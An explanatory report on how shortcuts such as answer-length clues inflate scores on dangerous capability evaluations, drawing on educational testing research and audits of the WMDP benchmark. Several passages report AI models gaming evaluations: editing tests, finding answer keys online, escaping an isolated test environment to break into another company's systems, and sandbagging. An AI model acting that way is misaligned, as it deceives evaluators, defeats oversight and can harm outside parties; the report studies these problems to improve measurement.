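# Shortcut solvability and the validity of dangerous capability evaluations

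## What dangerous capability tests measure, and what a shortcut is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has a skill that could enable serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most of these tests examine large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents. AI companies consult the results when deciding how to release a new model and which safeguards to add. A model can pass without having the skill, for instance because the right answer looks different from the wrong ones. It can also fail despite having the skill, for instance because it refused to answer.

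### Who runs the tests, and for which harms

The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes such tests as a key component of the companies' safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several developers publish their results in a system card or model card, a report released with a new model.

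The AI industry largely agrees on which harms to test for. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three areas the company tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to carry out the research that produces better AI.

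Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models, often in a short window before release. In the United States, the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

Independent evaluators also test models before release. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, 2026). Many outside evaluators get less time or access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external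 evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks, and can often only query the model and read its outputs. They argue that wider access would make evaluators less likely to miss dangerous skills or to overestimate a model's skills.

### The main formats

The simplest format is the multiple-choice question. The model picks one of several listed answers, and a program checks its choice against the answer key. WMDP, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test items) of hazardous knowledge, uses this format.

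In an open-ended test, the model writes its own answer, which a human expert or a second AI model then grades. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, as an open-ended test to make it "harder and more realistic". World-Class Bio, another open-ended test, covers biology that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it.

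Hacking tests usually require the model to take actions. In a capture-the-flag task, the model connects to a vulnerable server where the designers have hidden a secret string, the flag, and it passes if it submits that string. Grading only requires comparing two strings. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the drawbacks of this simple format. The typical task runs on a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with no defenders watching and few false trails. The result is pass or fail, with no credit for partial progress. Many of the public tasks were first used in competitions for people, who post their solutions online.

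A simulated network, or cyber range, addresses some of these complaints. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines with different operating systems, separates them with firewalls and adds monitoring tools. The model has to explore, back out of dead ends and apply what it learns on one machine to another. Evaluators can also check whether it achieved an effect, such as disrupting a piece of equipment, instead of looking for a string. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

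Human uplift studies test people. Researchers give one group access to an AI model and another only ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning people at random, and compare how well each group does a task. This measures how much the model helps someone who might misuse it, which researchers have to infer when they use any other format.

### From a marked answer to a decision

An evaluator who concludes that a model needs stronger safeguards has made four inferences: from graded answers to a score, from the score to a skill, from the skill to a risk in the world, and from the risk to a decision. SecureBio's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical virology, show how much each inference depends on assumptions.

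Turning marked items into a score involves choices. For example, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some safeguards disabled scored about 61%, but SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused. The score therefore covers only the questions it answered, and someone using the public version would get less help than 61% suggests.

The expert baseline on the same test is 21.6%. The model's higher score shows that it knows more practical virology than the typical specialist only if it got its marks by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Psychometricians, who study testing, call this knowledge or skill the test's construct. If the model instead used a shortcut, such as spotting which option the question-writer had taken most care over, the same score would not support that conclusion. On VCT-v2, a version that SecureBio describes as more shortcut-resistant, the model again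 scored about 61%. This is some evidence that the original score did not depend on such clues, although the two versions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

A model that knows virology may still not bring anyone closer to a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff. It leads to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. AI can add some rungs and leave others missing. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the AI group did.) Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found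 no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a study of that size can miss a modest effect, so it does not rule out an effect from the models of late 2026. It does show that skill at writing a protocol is weak evidence of an ability to carry it out.

These two failures need different fixes. Better answer options can make the score evidence of skill again, but they don't address the gap between having a protocol and producing a virus. That gap calls for a careful analysis of how attackers work, though such an analysis can't make a score valid if the model got its answers from clues in the test.

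Developers use capability thresholds to turn judgments about risk into decisions. These are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's description of High as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Test results directly inform these ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical for cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives as a reason that the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. Four months later the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating.

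Somebody draws a conclusion at each of these points. Validity is how far the evidence supports that conclusion, so it is a property of the conclusion rather than the test. A score of 61% may be good evidence that a model answers hard virology questions better than specialists do, but poor evidence that a novice with the model could grow a virus. Establishing validity largely means ruling out other explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates a study as measuring its construct reasonably well only if, among other things, the researchers define the construct precisely, distinguish it from neighbouring ones, and test or address rival explanations such as memorisation and pattern matching. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that audits of existing benchmarks show defective items and incidental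 phrasing can change results while the capability stays the same.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a way of getting an item marked correct that does not need the construct. Here is an invented and harmless item, from an imaginary test of laboratory troubleshooting:

*A laboratory moves its cell cultures to a different incubator, and two days later the cells stop growing. What should the staff check first?*

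- A. The lids
- B. The carbon dioxide level, because the growth medium depends on it to keep its acidity within the range the cells tolerate
- C. The labels
- D. The lamp

The answer is B. A model that knows nothing about cell culture can still choose it, even without seeing the question, because B is by far the longest option and the only one that gives a reason.

Suppose a second model can correctly explain why carbon dioxide matters. It might write that explanation without giving a letter, and the scoring program, which looks only for a letter, would mark it wrong. Or it might wrongly treat the question as a request for help growing a pathogen and refuse to answer. Either way it gets no point, while the first model got one without the relevant knowledge. Psychometricians would classify both errors as construct-irrelevant variance, which means systematic differences in scores caused by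 something other than the construct.

A shortcut need not be cheating in the everyday sense. Choosing the longest option, for example, breaks no rule. In its guidance on models that cheat in evaluations, the US standards agency NIST says that what matters for measurement is whether a solution departs from what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. This matters most for agents, models that can run code or search the web, because each tool adds unintended ways to pass. Some models have edited the tests that check their work, and others have looked up the answers online.

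Some shortcuts take more skill than the exercise they replace. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A model can pass an exercise with a stolen solution whether or not it has the skill being tested, so passing those exercises was not evidence of that skill, although the break-in itself was strong evidence that the models could hack.

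Three other things can distort a score and are easy to confuse with shortcuts. Memorisation is the most similar. If the training data contained the test's questions and answers, the model can recite them, so it again scores without needing the capability being tested. This problem arises before the test, and new questions fix it. A shortcut such as picking the longest option works even on new questions, as long as the question writer keeps making the correct option the longest. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from what happened when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Because it got the answers during the test, searching its training data for copied questions would not have caught the problem.

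Random guessing also earns marks without knowledge, but the amount is predictable. Any model that guesses at random on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, give or take four or five, and evaluators can allow for that. They don't know in advance how much a shortcut will raise a score, and the effect can differ between models. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve without cheating. Several leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, scores could rise between model generations partly because newer models are better at finding shortcuts.

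Deliberate under-performance, which researchers call sandbagging, lowers the score instead. A sandbagging model has the skill but holds it back, perhaps because it has recognised that it is being tested. The model that omitted its letter also scored too low, but a more forgiving scoring program would recover its marks. Such a program would not correct the score of a model that chose the wrong option on purpose.

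## What educational testing knows about test-wise candidates and flawed questions

Long before anyone tested a language model, teachers and examiners found that some candidates score well because they can read an examiner's habits, and that others lose marks on badly worded questions about things they know. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003), a psychology thesis that reviews the field, traces the idea of test-wiseness to 1946, when Lee Cronbach suggested that some people acquire a systematic way of taking tests that raises their scores above what their knowledge alone would earn. Much of the later evidence comes from medical and veterinary schools, which set many multiple-choice exams.

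### Two ways for a test to miss its construct

The view that validity belongs to conclusions rather than to tests owes much to Cronbach and to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994) names two major threats to validity. One is construct under-representation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something the test is not meant to measure. A driving test that consisted only of a written paper would have both faults, because it would leave out steering and slow readers would do worse on it however well they drove.

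Messick divides construct-irrelevant variance into difficulty and easiness. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes test-takers fail even though they have the knowledge or skill being tested. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading skill that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Construct-irrelevant easiness lets test-takers succeed without the knowledge or skill being tested. It can come from clues in a question's format or from familiar material. For example, a musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam will play it well without showing any skill at sight-reading. The American National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2003) makes the same distinction in its guide for question-writers, which warns against flaws that benefit the test-wise and against irrelevant difficulty.

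Both errors are systematic. A student who struggles with long questions this week will probably struggle with them next week, so adding more questions of the same kind does not average out the error the way it averages out lucky guesses.

Deciding what is irrelevant to a test requires an argument. Messick points out that skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. He thought the concept of irrelevance was especially important for realistic simulations, whose rich settings contain clues of their own. In a hacking test, likewise, whether searching the web for a published solution counts as part of hacking depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the test.

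A correlation with real performance does not establish that a test is valid either. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) repeats an example from the psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length predicts how fast people pack goods on an assembly line only because of how far they happen to sit from the materials. Similarly, scores on two multiple-choice tests could correlate simply because the test writers share the same bad habits.

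### What test-wise candidates do

In 1965 Millman, Bishop and Ebel published the outline of test-wiseness that most later measures draw on. They defined test-wiseness as a person's capacity to use the features of a test or the testing situation to get a high score, and held that it was logically independent of knowing the subject. The outline, which Nguyen reprints, has six strategies.

Four of these strategies would work with any examiner. Candidates manage their time, for instance by moving on from a question they can't answer quickly. They avoid careless errors by reading the directions and checking their work. They guess when it is worthwhile, which depends on whether the examiner deducts marks for wrong answers. They also reason from the options. For example, when only one option can be right, they rule out any two that imply each other.

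The remaining two depend on who wrote the test and why. Candidates consider the examiner's intent, for example by working out how sophisticated an answer the examiner expects. They also use cues, which are the examiner's consistent habits that set the right answer apart, such as making it longer, qualifying it more carefully or placing it in the middle.

Not all of this threatens validity. A candidate who runs out of time gets a score that understates what she knows, so learning to watch the clock makes her score more accurate. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) similarly distinguishes between coaching that familiarizes candidates with a format, which can correct scores that anxiety had kept too low, and coaching in test-wise strategies, which can raise scores without improving the skill being tested.

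Nguyen objects to the claim that test-wiseness is independent of the subject, because one of the deductive strategies is to strike out options that one knows to be wrong, and that takes some knowledge. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a model that cannot name the right laboratory technique but can rule out three wrong ones has shown partial knowledge, which might be of some use to an attacker. It gets the same mark as a model that shows no knowledge of the subject and finds the answer by picking the longest option.

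### The clues that give answers away

The right answer to the incubator question was long and carefully reasoned, and length is the best-known clue to a right answer. Rush, Rankin and White (2016) explain in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* that writers lengthen the right answer when they try to make it indisputable. Five more clues follow, each illustrated with an invented item.

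| Clue | Invented item | How it gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical match | To measure the sun's height above the horizon, an 18th-century sailor could use an: (A) compass (B) octant (C) barometer (D) log line | Only "octant" can follow "an". |
| Overlapping wording | What does the tension bar on a loom do? (A) Counts the rows (B) Lifts the frame (C) Keeps the threads under tension (D) Cuts the cloth | "Tension" appears in the question and in C. |
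| Absolute terms | What happens to bread dough in a cold kitchen? (A) It never rises (B) It usually rises more slowly (C) It always turns sour (D) All the yeast dies | Statements with "never", "always" or "all" are rarely true, which leaves B. |
| Odd one out | Why do beekeepers puff smoke into a hive? (A) To warm the bees (B) To heat the hive (C) To raise the temperature inside (D) To calm the bees | A, B and C amount to the same thing, and only one option can be right. |
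| Convergence | What does the recipe add, and when? (A) 8 g of salt, before kneading (B) 8 g of salt, after kneading (C) 8 g of sugar, before kneading (D) 4 g of salt, before kneading | B, C and D each differ from A in one detail, as if the writer had started from A and varied it. |

A careful editor can remove most of these clues. Convergence, which favours the option most like the others, is harder to remove because it comes from following the good advice that wrong options should be plausible. An easy way to write a plausible one is to change a detail of the right answer. Candidates can't apply the clues blindly, though, because convergence conflicts with the odd-one-out clue, which favours the option least like the rest.

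Clues are common in exams that teachers write. Nguyen describes a 1984 study in which Brozo, Schmelzer and Spires examined 1,220 questions from 43 college exams. They found a clue in 44% of the questions, and in 70% of those the clue led to the right answer. At those rates, someone who knew nothing would score about 45% on four-option questions by following every clue and guessing on the rest, compared with 25% by guessing alone.

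Rush and colleagues examined 1,925 questions from a veterinary school and found only 29% free of flaws. Among the multiple-choice questions, they recorded grammatical clues in 15% and found that the right answer was the longest option in 21%. With four or five options, the right answer would be the longest in 20–25% of questions by chance. Unless the raters marked only conspicuous cases, the 21% figure doesn't show that choosing the longest option would have beaten guessing.

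### How far flaws move scores

Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, studied four exams that a medical school had given to first- and second-year students. Three raters, who did not know how students had performed on each question, checked all 219 questions against 31 rules. The rules came from a review by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez of textbook advice and research on question-writing. One hundred of the questions broke at least one rule.

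The flawed questions were harder than the standard ones on three of the exams, by 4, 7 and 15 percentage points, and equally hard on the fourth. Students sat the four exams a total of 749 times. They reached the pass mark on the standard questions 646 times (86%) and on the flawed questions 574 times (77%). The 53% and 47% in the paper's abstract are each set's share of the combined passes, not pass rates. Most of the gap came from one exam, where 85% of students passed the standard questions and 50% passed the flawed ones.

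Downing concluded that as many as 10–15% of students might have wrongly failed because of flawed questions alone, which is probably too high. In 102 cases a student passed the standard questions and failed the flawed ones, but in 30 cases the reverse happened, and random error on short tests would produce some disagreements of both kinds. Subtracting the 30 cases from the 102 leaves 72, or about 10%. Even that figure assumes that the two sets of questions covered equally hard material, which the study did not control for.

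Downing also estimated how much of the variance in scores was construct-irrelevant. If both sets of questions measure the same knowledge, students' scores on them should correlate perfectly once random error is out of the way. A standard formula estimates that corrected correlation from the observed one and the reliability of each set (its freedom from random error):

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of set 1 × reliability of set 2)

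For the exam with the largest gap, this gives 0.45 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.62), or about 0.77. The two sets therefore share 0.77², or about 59%, of their variance, and about 41% is unshared. Across the four exams, the unshared variance ranged from 0 to 41%, with a median of 20%. Downing attributes it to the flaws, although a difference in topics between the two sets would have the same effect.

About two-thirds of the flawed questions had no clear point or asked which option was *not* true. Downing's results are therefore mainly evidence of construct-irrelevant difficulty. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) tested clues more directly in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*. They wrote pairs of questions on the same content, one with a particular flaw and one without, and gave 263 medical students one question from each pair. Making the right answer the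 longest raised the average score from 61.9% to 66.2%. Implausible wrong options raised it from 47.0% to 51.5%.

The effect of length is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers did not correct for running ten comparisons. They also divided the students by surname rather than at random. Their more useful finding is that they counted only four of their ten predictions about the effects of flaws as confirmed. They expected that asking which option was not true would lower scores, but it raised them by 10 points. Reading through a test for flaws is therefore a poor way to tell how far its scores are off, or even in which direction.

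Medical students can often answer questions from knowledge, without needing clues. For *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, Royal and Hedgpeth (2013) therefore gave 63 questions from the University of North Carolina's medical school to 14 of its office staff, none of whom had training in medicine or the sciences. After each question, the staff reported how they had chosen their answer. They reported guessing at random nearly half the time, and those guesses were right about 24% of the time. When they reported using a cue in the question or partial knowledge, they were right 45–49% of the time.

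On questions that medical students had found easy, the staff did slightly better using cues than using partial knowledge. The cues may have made some of those questions easy for the students too. The percentages are rough because they come from 14 people reporting their own strategies, but the method can help find flawed questions. *A Simple Methodology* (Royal, Hedgpeth and Posner, 2019) applied it to a veterinary exam and identified flawed questions by the inflated success rates of untrained staff.

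Experiments on training give mixed results, partly because the courses taught different things. Nguyen reports that Samson's 1985 meta-analysis of 24 studies of schoolchildren found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to the 63rd percentile. Programmes of five to seven weeks produced a gain of 0.56, compared with 0.22 for those of a week or less. Most programmes taught basics such as following directions and using time well, so part of the gain may have come from removing difficulties unrelated to what the tests measured. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) found a similar average gain of 0.26 across 28 studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.42.

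Spotting clues helps candidates less on professionally written tests. Flynn and Anderson taught undergraduates four clues in 1977, including length and absolute terms, and saw no gain on standardised tests of ability and achievement, according to Nguyen. The tests may have contained few of those clues. In 1982, Smith taught high-school students to use convergence, and they gained 39 points on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, but nothing on the mathematics part. This is a single experiment, but it is consistent with the idea that editing removes cruder clues and leaves convergence in place.

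### Why item statistics can approve a flawed question

Examiners also check how each question performed. Their main tool is discrimination, which measures how well success on a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A simple version takes the share of top scorers who got the question right and subtracts the share of bottom scorers who did. Rush and colleagues give about 0.20 as the target and recommend reviewing questions below 0.10.

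Masters (1988), in *Item discrimination*, warned that a high discrimination value can be a bad sign. A question may give able candidates an advantage beyond what their ability gives them, because success on it also depends on a second trait that tends to accompany ability, such as test-wiseness.

Suppose 70% of the top group and 40% of the bottom group know the answer to a question. Ignoring lucky guesses, its discrimination is 0.30. If a clue is added, and 60% of the top group and 20% of the bottom group spot it among those who don't know the answer, the top group's success rate becomes 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.60) = 0.88, and the bottom group's becomes 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.52. Discrimination rises to 0.36, so the flawed question looks better than the sound one.

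If 40% of each group had spotted the clue, the success rates would have been 0.82 and 0.64, and discrimination would have dropped to 0.18, which might have alerted an editor to a problem. Editors can use the statistic to detect a clue that strong and weak candidates use equally well, but they can miss one that strong candidates use much better. Masters adds that examiners make the problem worse if they treat the most discriminating questions as the best ones or give them extra weight.

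In real exams, flaws barely show up in these statistics. Pais, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, found that average discrimination in anatomy exams was 0.36 for standard questions and 0.33 for those with badly written options. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, questions discriminated slightly better when the right answer was the longest (0.29 against 0.25). Masters feared an effect in this direction, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. High reliability doesn't rule out flaws either, because it reflects only random error, and a flaw that affects the same students every time isn't random. In three of Downing's four exams, the flawed sets were more reliable than the standard ones after adjustment for the number of questions.

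The severity of the problem depends on how closely test-wiseness correlates with ability, and the evidence is divided. Boston University's *New Study Highlights the Importance of Careful Multiple-Choice Question Construction* reports that unclear questions disproportionately hurt weaker students, and that high performers seem better at working around flaws. But Pham and colleagues describe an earlier study in which flawed tests hurt high achievers and not low achievers.

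Other work suggests that test-wiseness is partly a separate skill. In a 1996 study by Bridgeman and Morgan, cited by Nguyen, some high-achieving school students did well on multiple-choice tests and worse on essays, while others did the reverse. These differences carried over to other tests in the same formats. The effect of test-wiseness varies by subject. In a 1974 study by Rowley, it explained 7% of the variance in multiple-choice vocabulary scores after allowing for how well pupils did without answer options, and almost none in mathematics.

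### What carries over to AI models

These studies tested people, so applying their findings to language models requires some inference. But models have had ample opportunity to become test-wise, because their training text is likely to include old exams, answer keys and advice on taking tests. For example, a University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) web page teaches students to look for pairs of opposites and for the longest option. The schoolchildren in Samson's study gained more from weeks of training than from days, and a model may have read more exam questions than any person could.

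A model could also learn question-writers' habits that nobody has identified. Checking a test for the classic clues is worthwhile, but a test with none of them may still contain others. The method that worked in North Carolina is hard to repeat with models, because it relied on people who were good at exams but ignorant of medicine. A model that can exploit subtle clues has usually been trained on a lot of biology too. Evaluators can instead hide the question and show the model only the options, as researchers have done with tests of hazardous knowledge.

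The usual item statistics carry over poorly to model evaluations because they require a population of test-takers. Each of Downing's exams had between 177 and 199 students. An evaluator may have a handful of models, several of them successive versions from one company, trained on much the same text. Item discrimination calculated from so few and such similar candidates means little.

A deeper problem is that variance refers only to differences between candidates. If every model used a clue equally well, the clue would create no variance, yet every score would be too high. This wouldn't matter to a university that only wanted to rank its applicants, but it matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed capability threshold, because 10 extra points can put a model above it. The extra points would also distort a comparison with human experts if the experts made less use of the clue.

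Masters' warning matters more if models get better at spotting clues as their other abilities improve. A question that newer models answer correctly and older ones miss would look like a good measure of progress in virology, even if the newer models were only better at spotting the clue. On an invented test with a usable clue in every question, and with lucky guesses again ignored, a model that knows 20% of the answers and spots the clue in half of the remaining questions scores 60%. A successor that knows no more virology but spots the clue in 90% of the remaining questions scores 92%.

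Clues can also make progress look smaller than it is. If the successor knew 80% of the answers and used clues to get 90% of the rest, it would score 98%. Its knowledge would have risen by 60 points but its score by only 38, because clues had already inflated the older model's score. A model that knows less has more questions left on which clues can raise its score.

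## Clues in the answer options of hazardous-knowledge tests

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a test of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on hacking. Someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the biology part by always choosing the longest option, while random guessing would score 25%. This affects developers who report WMDP scores as evidence about a model's risks, and researchers who use the test to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

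### Why WMDP asks about neighbouring knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a test that any researcher could run, because companies and governments kept most of their tests of hazardous knowledge private. But a public list of questions about building weapons would help attackers, so they asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some questions cover precursors, such as published research on making pathogens more transmissible, which someone would need to understand before developing a new virus. Others cover chemistry related to the most sensitive material without including it, or components of a cyberweapon, such as its payload.

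Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000. They first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Two further experts checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the whole test against US export controls.

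A proxy is useful only if models that have knowledge of the neighbouring material also tend to have knowledge of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They gave the public and the withheld questions to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning, a procedure meant to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model. Each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

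That result supports the proxy, but it can't rule out that models used clues in the answer options. Both sets came from the same project, so the withheld questions probably reflect the same writing habits. A model that scored higher on one set because the correct answers were longer would also score higher on the other.

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But they warned that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. Clues in the answer options are a second reason for caution about high scores, since a model may have used them to answer correctly without having the knowledge.

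### How developers used WMDP in 2026

Developers still report WMDP scores two years later. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 90.0% for biology, 85.3% for chemistry and 90.1% for hacking. xAI lists WMDP among its safety-threshold evaluations and concludes that the model was below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. xAI describes the questions as probing "operationally sensitive dual-use knowledge", although Li and colleagues took care to leave sensitive information out.

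Grok 4.6's biology score of 90% is far higher than it could get by only picking long options, so it must be able to answer most of the questions in some other way, either because it knows the biology or because it saw the public questions and answers in training. Clues in the answer options matter more when a score is in the middle of the range.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP for Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. The models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection used Beam's score, alongside other evidence, to rate the model's effect on the risk of chemical weapons as "Limited". For biology, the company used newer tests instead.

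The report notes that WMDP tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions and does not show whether a model could complete a multi-step task. It compares the scores with the 25% expected from random guessing. But if the chemistry questions contain clues like those in the biology questions, a model with no knowledge of chemistry could score above 25%, and random guessing would be the wrong baseline.

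### What three models did with the options alone

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, audited the biology part because they needed it for an experiment on whether a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if they removed the relevant text from its training data. If such a model still scored well above 25%, they had to know whether it had learned some of the biology anyway or was using clues.

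They first tried always choosing the longest option, which gave the 46%. In the veterinary exams described earlier, the longest option was correct in only 21% of questions.

They then ran a choices-only test, in which a model sees the four options but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3 70B's score, because Meta, its developer, says the model's training data ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models beat the longest-option rule, but only by 4 to 9 percentage points, so length alone could explain much of their success.

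All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, which is 31.81% of the biology part. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14% of the questions (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), or 179. Random guessing would have produced about 20. The models were therefore responding to much the same features of the options.

Option length can't be the only one of those features. O'Brien and colleagues print four of the 405 questions as examples, and the right option is the longest in three of them. In two of those three, it is only two characters longer than the next longest option, a difference a model is unlikely to have detected. Some of the features may not be flaws. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a model can answer correctly from the options alone by unproblematic means.

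O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The published scores imply that the three models answered about 34%, 29% and 27% of the robust questions correctly from the options alone. This is close to chance, but the selection guaranteed some of the drop in scores because it removed only questions that all three models had answered correctly. A different model might find clues in the robust questions that these three missed.

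Removing the shortcut questions lowers every model's score. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own unfiltered model with six other open-weight models of similar size.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
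| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 87.65% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

The seven models score 8 to 10 points lower on the robust questions than on the full set, but they rank in the same order. This suggests that clues inflate each model's score but do little to change their ranking. That is reassuring for a comparison between models like Reflection's, if clues have the same effect in the chemistry questions as in the biology ones, but not for a comparison with a fixed capability threshold.

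*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found a smaller drop for another model, from 85.2% on the full biology part to 80.1% on a set called WMDP-Bio-Robust. Despite the name, this is a different set, with 811 paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing can remove clues in the wording and make memorised answers less useful, so either effect could explain the 5-point drop.

There is less evidence on the hacking part. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of its questions after finding that unlearning held up poorly on them. An attack on the model raised its accuracy on 21 of these. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The paper also notes that the wording of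 some questions gives the answer away.

### Scoring each answer separately

The last column of the table comes from a version of the test in which the model cannot compare the answer options. The program shows the model the question with one possible answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer as a continuation. After doing this for all four answers, the program selects the most probable one. Researchers call this a cloze format, after the fill-in-the-gap exercises used in schools.

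A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. For an answer made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score is:

score = [log P(*t*₁ | question) + log P(*t*₂ | question, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | question, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)] ÷ length of the answer

Each logarithm is negative or zero, so a long answer would usually get a lower total because it has more tokens. Dividing by length corrects for this.

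In the incubator question from the first section, the model would receive "The lids" and the long answer about carbon dioxide in separate runs, so it could not use the fact that one option was much longer than the rest, or that only one gave a reason.

Questions that ask which option is *most* likely, or that include "all of the above", make no sense in this format because answering them requires seeing the whole list. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 such questions and removed them, leaving 1,076. This set still includes many of the shortcut questions, so it is not a subset of the 868 robust questions. The researchers relied on the change of format to make the clues less useful.

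The seven models score 16 to 26 points lower on this version than on the full multiple-choice test. Not all of that difference comes from clues, because the format is harder even for a model that knows the subject. The model can no longer rule out wrong options by comparing them with the right one. The format also adds construct-irrelevant difficulty by rewarding a model for assigning high probability to the answer's exact wording, so a model that knows the fact but would phrase it differently can lose the point.

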